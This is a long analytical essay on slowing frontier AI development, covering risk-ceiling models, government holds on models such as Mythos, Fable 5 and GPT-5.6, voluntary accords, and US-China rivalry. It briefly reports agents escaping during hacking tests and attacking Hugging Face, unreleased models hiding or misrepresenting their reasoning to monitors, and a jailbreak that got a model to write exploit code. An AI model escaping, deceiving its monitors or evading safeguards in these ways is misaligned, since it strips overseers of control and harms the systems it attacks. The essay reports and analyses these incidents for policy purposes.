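
Under the fourth option in the August proposals, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and a company might have to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. The company could advance quickly whenever it had a good safety case, which is a documented argument, open to outside checking, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Companies would also have a reason to agree on a less efficient but safer kind of AI, since this would lower the risk for each of them.

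A 1% limit is less strict than it sounds because it applies to each company every month. Three companies that stayed exactly at the limit for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42%.

Lifland and colleagues called the risk limit their best guess at the ideal system, but warned that it needed preparation and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse it. Westover argued in a November post that nobody should rely on safety cases yet, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to use their own judgment under heavy pressure to let development continue, so a company could get approval by writing a long, plausible document, without needing to hide anything.

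Westover also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, in case the brakes are weaker than expected. A company may discover how to build a dangerous model before it builds one, and a thief could take that knowledge. Safety cases may also discourage the tests they depend on. If a bad result can halt development, a company has a reason not to run hacking tests like the one that exposed OpenAI's agents.

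These are good reasons not to make a safety case the only limit on the speed of development, but they don't show that assessors should let a company use a model without one. Westover himself wants risk assessment to inform the pace. Lifland thinks the government should be able to block dangerous training, even though this would cause disputes, because the alternative is to trust the companies.

### Committing before anyone knows how well safety research works

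A slowdown gives more protection if safety research is productive, but nobody has measured how productive it is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines what a regulator can promise before knowing this. The hazard model resembles the one Gan uses for racing, with an 18-month takeoff period and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The regulator promises to keep the combined hazard from all three companies below 4.9% a month. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could catch up during a longer delay.

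Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. If every chip were used for safety research, and that research were as productive as Gan assumes, this would take about 17 months. The two promises allow 30 months in total (18 plus 12), and the company also has to develop the model in that time. If safety research were half as productive, it alone would take 34 months, and the company couldn't keep both promises under any rule.

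Gan's solution is to use all chips for safety research for the first year, while total compute quadruples. Capability research then needs only 12.5% of the chips to repeat the original 18 months of progress exactly, compared with 50% at full speed. The rest go to safety research. The plan keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at 69% the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

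Customers would get nothing for 30 months, so a company that depends on sales could hardly do this without public money. Over five years, customers would lose 13% of the service's value. If the regulator could be confident that safety research was as productive as assumed, the year of learning could shrink to 7.5 months and the loss to 4.1%. Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be very valuable, even if it didn't improve the research.

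Gan compares six rules. One sets a ceiling on risk, so the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. The delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The other five rules fix the dates in advance and let the risk vary. The table shows the extreme case in which safety research achieves nothing.

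| Rule | What the company does | Chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Leaves 7.7% of compute for capability research | 5.4 points higher |
| Pause for customers | Uses all chips to serve customers for a year | 4.7 points lower |
| Pause for safety | Moves capability research chips to safety for a year | 4.7 points lower |
| Lag on research models | Uses models from 21 months earlier | 16.8 points higher |
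| Safety floor | Moves some customer chips to safety | No change |
| Risk ceiling | Slows down whenever the hazard reaches the limit | The final model stays out of reach |

As in Gan's racing model, if a company learns nothing during the extra months it spends with each risky model, those months only add risk. A lag is worst because it slows research most near the end, when models are most dangerous. A pause in this case lowers the risk if it starts before about month 13 and raises it if it starts later. The table shows the effect of pausing at the start, when the company waits while its models are still fairly safe and then passes through the dangerous stages faster because it has more chips.

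That result assumes that doubling the speed of development only doubles the danger of each month. If sudden jumps are more dangerous than that, the faster catch-up could cancel the benefit, so the result would not reassure anyone who worries about an overhang.

Gan also tried ten more realistic versions of how safety research might work. Compute floors lowered the chance of catastrophe in all of them, by between 15 and 71 percentage points, and a pause for safety lowered it by between 21 and 68. The ceiling did best in some versions, lowering the chance by as much as 74 points, but raised it by 24 points in its worst one. The lag's effect ranged from a fall of 36 points to a rise of 12. A limit on risk can increase the overall chance of catastrophe because time spent waiting near the limit is dangerous. If the three companies together spent two years just under Gan's ceiling, the chance of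 catastrophe would be 69%.

Rules that move chips into safety work early are therefore the safer choice when the regulator knows little. A late delay is worthwhile if stronger models make safety research much more productive, or if the danger continues after the takeoff period. In Gan's main scenario, the best time to start a year-long pause is the very beginning, whereas Bostrom advises hurrying first and pausing late. This holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. The best start moves to about month 9 only if half of what researchers learn early also stops applying to later models, and waiting until then lowers the final risk from 30% to 27%.

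Safety research can get its chips from customers instead of capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that doing this, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. With the same limit on what customers lose, the best rule that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. Delay also hurts customers, since they wait longer for better models. A regulator who mainly wants more safety research may therefore not need a slowdown, but the remaining risk is still far above the 8% from learning first.

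These percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments and on Gan's choices about how danger and knowledge grow. The paper also assumes that companies obey the rules and that assessors can observe the hazard. The assumption about assessors favours the ceiling, because it is the only one of the six rules that requires anyone to measure danger directly.

### One company under two rules

Lifland supports much of Amodei's proposed law but disagrees with him about its main limit on development. Amodei would block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards, while Lifland prefers a compute cap. To compare the two rules, suppose that Larsen and Dean's example company would, without either rule, finish a model with dangerous hacking ability at the start of June 2027 and need two more months to develop adequate safeguards.

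Under Amodei's rule, the company works at full speed until June. From then until August, the regulator stops it from selling the model or using it without safeguards. But most of the company's capability research can continue on older models, so the next generation may be delayed by much less than two months. If the assessors wrongly accept the safeguards in June, the rule causes no delay.

A 15% cap from January would delay the same model until about October, according to Gan's arrival formula. Safety researchers would get four extra months before the dangerous model existed, whether or not anyone had recognised the danger. However, the cap would not stop the company from selling the model without safeguards once it arrived. If the safeguards were ready in June, customers would wait four months for a safe model, although they would have far more chips running the older ones in the meantime.

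OpenAI's experience with Astra partly supports each side. A threshold in the company's own rules slowed the model, but OpenAI judged its own safeguards, and another of its agents escaped less than three weeks after the release. An outside assessor might have been stricter but would also have lacked reliable tests.

If a government had to choose only one rule for January 2027, the cap looks better, because auditors can count chips more reliably than anyone can estimate a monthly risk of catastrophe. The government would still need something like Amodei's rule to keep a dangerous model off the market. The think tank IFP proposes a compromise in which companies move compute from risky research to serving customers or safety work only after automated research passes a risk threshold. The example company would keep its full research budget until it crossed the threshold, so the rule wouldn't slow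 harmless progress, but it would again depend on detecting a sudden rise in risk in time.

Both sides already support a waiting period, though Lifland wants one longer than 90 days. To enforce even a short one, auditors would have to trace which model did which work on which chips, and those records would also let them enforce a cap.

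## Finished models held back from release

In 2026 the US government intervened several times in who could use a finished AI model, but it did not intervene in the training of new ones. Companies also chose to hold back some models themselves. A company's own researchers can keep using a model that customers can't, so holding back its release slows development only if the company loses money or help that its research needs.

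The first major model held back in 2026 was Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April. It could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" in software and write the code to exploit them, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix their own vulnerabilities. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls Mythos the first major language model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, whose developer delayed general release for fear of harm to society. Fears that GPT-2 would flood the world with misinformation proved overblown.

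Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards and passed questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

### The June export order

Both versions were on the market for three days. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both versions for every customer.

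The order relied on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. They can also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreigner inside the country gains access to controlled technology. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used these powers against a particular frontier model.

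The Commerce Department's letter didn't explain its security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 back in use, so its account may understate the danger.

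Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says it should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Some observers had little sympathy. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who remarked that a government will eventually believe you if you "describe your product as a munition in every press release". Anthropic had spent two months telling people how dangerous Mythos was.

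On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Anthropic promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing.

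The order also restricted use of the model inside the company, which is unusual for a hold on release, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The effect on research was probably tiny, since American employees could legally keep using the model and everyone still had the older ones. Even if every researcher had lost the model for those 19 days and had worked 5% more slowly without it (an invented figure), Anthropic would have lost about a day of progress.

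Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, speculated that people worried about extinction might welcome the order because it could slow AI down. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". But companies could have kept training new models during such a halt until their money ran out.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

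When OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

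The limited preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback on them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI was planning two more weeks of testing by human experts, so some of that wait might have happened anyway.

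OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Ball called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

A White House official disagreed, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). But GovConWire reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had written a week earlier of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A company that had just seen the government shut down its main rival's best product would have found a request hard to refuse, whether or not the law required it to comply.

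The timing also shows how little a check before release can cover. Officials had spent two weeks on what customers might do with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, but the serious accident happened inside OpenAI. The company announced on the night of 7 July that the wide launch would go ahead. On 8 July it began the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, with Sol among the models tested. It released Sol to the public on 9 July.

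### The government's vetting plan

The White House wanted a regular procedure to replace these improvised ones. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order forbids mandatory licensing. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* compares the framework to a mandatory Biden-era rule that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Several developers had already agreed in May to give CAISI early access, according to EY.

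In early August, officials went over the finished framework with the leading companies. The capability level at which a model qualifies for testing is classified (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*), so the public couldn't see the framework (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the government must also develop the framework transparently.

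One advantage of keeping the threshold secret is that companies can't easily aim just below it. The startup founder Siméon Campos told Axios that companies could "game" the tests that decide how strictly the government treats a model (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats a company it dislikes the same as one it favours, which is a serious drawback after the dispute over Fable 5.

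Even 30 days of vetting would leave a company free to use the new model in its own research. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposed would instead keep the model out of capability research while letting customers use it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI. The others were Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that each company should have:

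1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should ensure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

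The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

The accord's first layer applies during training, so unlike the vetting plan, the accord covers models that a company never releases. But it sets no penalty for companies that ignore it and no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding". Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies that signed already had several of the practices in place. Such controls had not stopped OpenAI's agents in July. The outside auditor is the most useful layer, but the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, which decides what to do about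 them.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. OpenAI signed it during its second training halt, which it had begun on its own and ended two days later. Gan's racing model gives no reason to expect a slowdown from this kind of accord.

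### Stronger models kept inside

By August, Anthropic was known to be using at least one model that it didn't plan to sell. The company's risk report described an unreleased "Model 2", which seemed to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Staff used both "heavily" for coding, agent work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said Model 2 was one of the exploratory models that it routinely trains without planning to release them. So an unreleased model isn't always one that the company considers too dangerous. But Anthropic was also less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements.

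In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written a misleading version of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

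OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed development as well as release, saying that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson pointed to the company's delay in pretraining.

The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common their view is in companies with thousands of employees. The existence of the stronger models is much easier to believe. Anthropic has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. One of its mathematicians produced the proof with an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model has helped to solve hundreds of other problems.

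### What a hold does to the pace

| Model | Who held it back | Length of the hold | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Anthropic | Nine weeks until a safeguarded version came out | Not restricted |
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department | 19 days | Barred to foreign employees |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | 13 days of limited preview | Continued, including hacking tests |
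| Model 2 | Anthropic | No plan to release it as of August | Heavy |

None of these holds clearly slowed the development of a later model. A hold might even speed research up slightly at first, because the company doesn't need chips to serve a model it hasn't released. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 19% of its compute for customers and 64% for capability research. If a hold let the company move a quarter of its customer compute to capability research, research compute would rise by about 7%. Software progress would be about 3% faster, according to Greenblatt's formula. The real gain is probably smaller, since most customers would switch to the company's older models, which need chips too.

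Losing revenue can slow a company that holds back a model, but the effect takes time. Kahn suggested in June that the export order could put investors off Anthropic's planned share offering. By late September, the company's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and the shares began trading in November. The 19-day interruption doesn't seem to have deterred investors. A year without new products would be much harder to finance, unless a company could earn money from a model without releasing it. Some of the people who spoke to Mills favour a similar arrangement, in which companies keep frontier models internal and give the public access through products for business, science and mathematics. A company could then keep its income while using the model to speed up its own research, so holding the model back would hardly slow the company.

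Holding finished models back for a long time also makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, restraint breaks down if too much time passes between building a model and releasing it, because a firm can race in secret during that time. Each extra month before release gives firms longer to race undetected, unless inspectors can see unreleased models.

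### Time for defenders and the cost of secrecy

The best reason to hold back a finished model is to give defenders a head start. If a bank's engineers get a model like Mythos before criminals do, they can find and fix flaws while few attackers can find them. By June, about 200 firms had access through Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, and Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for organisations to examine their systems. OpenAI later did something similar with Astra, at first limiting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

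Holding back a model gives defenders a head start only until somebody else releases a comparable one. When Anthropic announced in April that it was holding back Mythos, OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, though it also planned to limit access to a few companies. Defenders also need to have the model while everyone else waits. The June order failed on this point because it took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners for two weeks.

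The argument against holding back finished models is that people outside the company know less about what exists. Lawmakers and employers judge AI by the models they can try, which may be well behind the ones AI companies use internally. Independent researchers also need access to a model to look for faults in it. Amazon's researchers, for example, could report a gap in Fable 5's safeguards because they had access to it. Holding a model back also doesn't prevent accidents inside the company.

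Some of this ignorance is avoidable, because a company can describe a model without releasing it. Anthropic did so with Mythos in April, and outsiders know about Model 2 because the company's policy requires regular risk reports. Publishing such descriptions would preserve most of the benefit for defenders, and the public would learn roughly how advanced the best models are. Competitors would learn this too and might hurry to catch up, as they do in Ding's model of safety warnings.

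## Rivalry between the United States and China

Proposals to slow American AI companies usually meet the objection that China would keep going and take the lead. President Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown for this reason, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already called a Chinese lead the biggest AI risk America faces, above safety and unemployment. Hu Dingkun complained about this ranking in *Who is the "supervillain" of global AI?* (2026), published in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily. Even Amodei, who wants a slowdown, wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

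The objection assumes that the American lead is short enough that a slowdown could erase it. It also assumes that China wants the same kind of AI as the United States, and that Chinese companies could keep up their pace without newer American models to learn from.

### The size of the lead

Researchers measure the American lead by giving each country's best models the same tests and working out how long ago an American model first matched the best current Chinese score. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites such comparisons by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In January 2026, Epoch AI used its own index to find that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average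 since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In September 2026, the Chinese columnist Hu Xijin put the gap at only a few months in *The US side is truly desperate*.

All of these figures compare released models. OpenAI and Anthropic have much stronger models that they haven't released, so their lead in development is probably longer, unless Chinese companies are holding back just as much. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a small lead could also grow if the leader is the first to have models that speed up its research. Six months is a reasonable figure for planning a slowdown, though the true lead may well be longer.

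### Whether China wants the same thing

Chinese officials mostly talk about spreading the use of AI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how much of the economy should use AI, and Hu Dingkun boasts of cheap open models that African developers use to build tools in local languages. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's stated aim is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence.

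China's chip purchases are better evidence of its priorities than anyone's statements. Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. Bessent said in November that they had ordered few because China wanted to build up its own chip industry, which he said was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A government that expected superintelligence within two years, and expected the winner to take everything, would want every H200 it could get. Beijing seems to care more about independence from American suppliers than about developing AI quickly. But Chinese companies may also have ordered few H200s because they could use better chips abroad.

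Even if China mainly wants useful, cheap AI, it could start racing out of fear. Patell and Guest warn that foreign governments might develop AI more recklessly if they thought the United States was about to gain overwhelming power over them. American officials who describe AI as a contest with one winner make that fear more reasonable. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) calls the story of an existential contest with China a convenient shield against regulating the technology industry, though its convenience doesn't settle whether it is true.

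### What Chinese companies learn from American models

Distillation is training a model on the answers of a more capable one. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models since late 2024. According to Hu Xijin, the agencies called distillation central to how these companies build their models.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made a more specific accusation in July. He said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model, and had probably trained its models on restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026)). Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, when Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days because of the June export order. Unless Moonshot got access some other way, Fable could have helped only with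 the last stages of K3's training.

China's foreign ministry denies the accusations and credits the country's own research. Hu Xijin adds that Europe and Japan can buy the best chips and use every American model, yet haven't built models that match China's. That is a good argument that distillation doesn't explain all of China's progress, but Chinese companies might still be slower without it.

Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but delayed it. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If losing access to the answers of existing American models slows Z.AI, having no newer American models to learn from would probably slow it too. This is one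 anonymous account of one company, so it can't show how large the effect is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies trail by six months and that American companies stop training for a year but keep selling their existing models. Chinese companies catch up after six months. If they then advance half as fast because they have nobody to learn from, they end the year three months ahead, instead of the six they would have gained at full speed. The United States still loses its lead, but the frontier also advances more slowly than it would have without the pause.

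If American companies delayed only their releases and continued development, the American lead would grow because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

### Chip controls as a brake

Rivalry can also slow development when one country restricts the other's supplies. For a long time, American export controls did not cover remote access, so a data centre in South-East Asia could buy advanced Nvidia chips and rent them over the internet to a Chinese company. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to crack down on such rentals and on smuggling, and not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

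Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for advanced American chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, but people familiar with its plans told The Business Times that the interval could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

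Moonshot's estimate describes the worst case, since some data centres may get licences and others may evade the rule. In that case, Moonshot would advance half as far in a year and fall about six months further behind, assuming each release brought as much improvement as before. American companies could then also move at half speed without losing ground to Moonshot.

The rule doesn't require the leading companies to slow down, and it might even speed them up. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are already approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7% in about four weeks, to $7.19 an hour, though the rule may not be the only reason. The rule therefore slows the companies in second place, while the leaders could move faster by using the chips those companies give up.

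Controls also encourage Chinese companies to do more with fewer chips. In late November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the US government and American AI companies as clamping down on Chinese developers at the same time. It should therefore become clearer over the coming year how far better design can make up for reduced access to chips and to American models' answers.

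AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported in October that China had also proposed export controls, in a draft list covering 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The controls would hardly slow development in China, and they would slow American companies only if those companies depended on unpublished Chinese methods.

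### Talks between the two governments

Xi Jinping made a three-day state visit to the United States in September 2026, his first trip to Washington in more than a decade. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Both sides confirmed the channel after the summit, which New Vision's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) called "short on breakthroughs".

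A hotline doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, but it could be useful after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. If escaped agents broke into Chinese systems, Beijing might have only hours to decide whether the United States had ordered the break-in.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. According to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. That agreement covers the military use of AI but not its development. The disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved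 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

China's response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Beijing Daily reposted a commentary, *Taking aim at China's AI* (2026), which mocked the essay for posing as a stand against "involution", the Chinese term for ruinous competition. Asked about American calls to slow down, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026)).

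The critics of Amodei's essay have a point. It called for restraint and also asked for chips to be kept from China, which from Beijing looks like a slowdown designed to keep America ahead. But the critics attacked his motives rather than his account of the danger, and Xi himself talks about keeping AI under control. China has also built its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Huanqiu's *Former US defence official hypes "Chinese AI threat"* (2026), 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July.

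### Three ways out

Amodei, the AI Futures Project, and Scher and colleagues all want to slow AI without giving China the lead, but they disagree about when China has to join an agreement to slow down.

| Proposal | First step | What China must accept | What somebody must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Pace American companies and tighten chip controls | Nothing at first | American companies' conduct, and where chips go |
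| AI Futures Project | Pause AI research in the United States | A negotiated slowdown soon afterwards | That the pause is real, then both sides' compliance |
| Scher and colleagues | Build confidence, then sign a treaty | Strict limits on training and research | Chips, training runs and researchers worldwide |

Amodei's plan relies on the American lead to allow a slowdown and on chip controls to extend that lead. Embedded evaluators would check the American companies. Customs and licensing officials would have to find out where advanced chips end up and who rents them. He would make agreements with China only on limits that both sides could verify.

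Lifland objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Even a one-year delay, the shorter of those Amodei hopes for, would require the controls to double a six-month lead. If the controls halved Chinese companies' speed, doubling the lead would take about a year of strict enforcement.

A longer American lead could also be dangerous. Patell and Guest discuss the risk that a rival would attack the United States to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. They suggest that the United States promise never to use AI to threaten another country's survival, and back the promise with measures that would punish a breach or make one impossible. They admit that this is hard, because the gains from breaking the promise could be enormous and a later government might have different aims. A Chinese lead could carry a similar risk. Hu Xijin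 reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed considering military strikes on Chinese data centres if China looked likely to reach AGI first.

The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The US government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

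A pause is a more convincing signal than a speech because the United States gives up part of its lead. But China has to be able to verify the pause, and Beijing would have little reason to believe American inspectors who said that no chips were training new models. Convincing it would probably mean letting Chinese experts into American data centres, or at least giving them records they could check.

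The plan's main weakness is the time it would take to negotiate. If China is six months behind, its negotiators could prolong the talks until its companies caught up. The first Soviet-American talks on limiting nuclear arsenals took two and a half years, and an expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties. Lifland's fallback partly addresses this problem because the United States could resume development before it lost its lead, but that lead would be smaller than it is now. Amodei rejects a general pause altogether.

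Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, have drafted a treaty that Lifland names as one of the deals a pause could lead to. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. The upper limit is a hundredth of 10^26 operations, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. People could keep using existing models. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems.

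Inspectors would have to find the world's AI chips, and governments would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and intelligence to locate them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. At the monitored sites, inspectors would at first need constant physical access to tell whether chips were running old models or training new ones.

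Chip limits alone would not work for long. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues use, which is close to Carlsmith's, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years. Sixteen chips could then train it in three days. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, which is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

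This is the most intrusive part of the treaty, and it would be hard to enforce between countries that spy on each other. According to Hu Xijin, the CIA's deputy director said in September that private Chinese AI companies were legitimate targets for American intelligence. Spies might help detect cheating, but Beijing would suspect that an inspector who interviewed its best researchers was there to steal their work. Scher and colleagues concede that inspections could expose secrets and that governments could abuse the powers the treaty gives them, but they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

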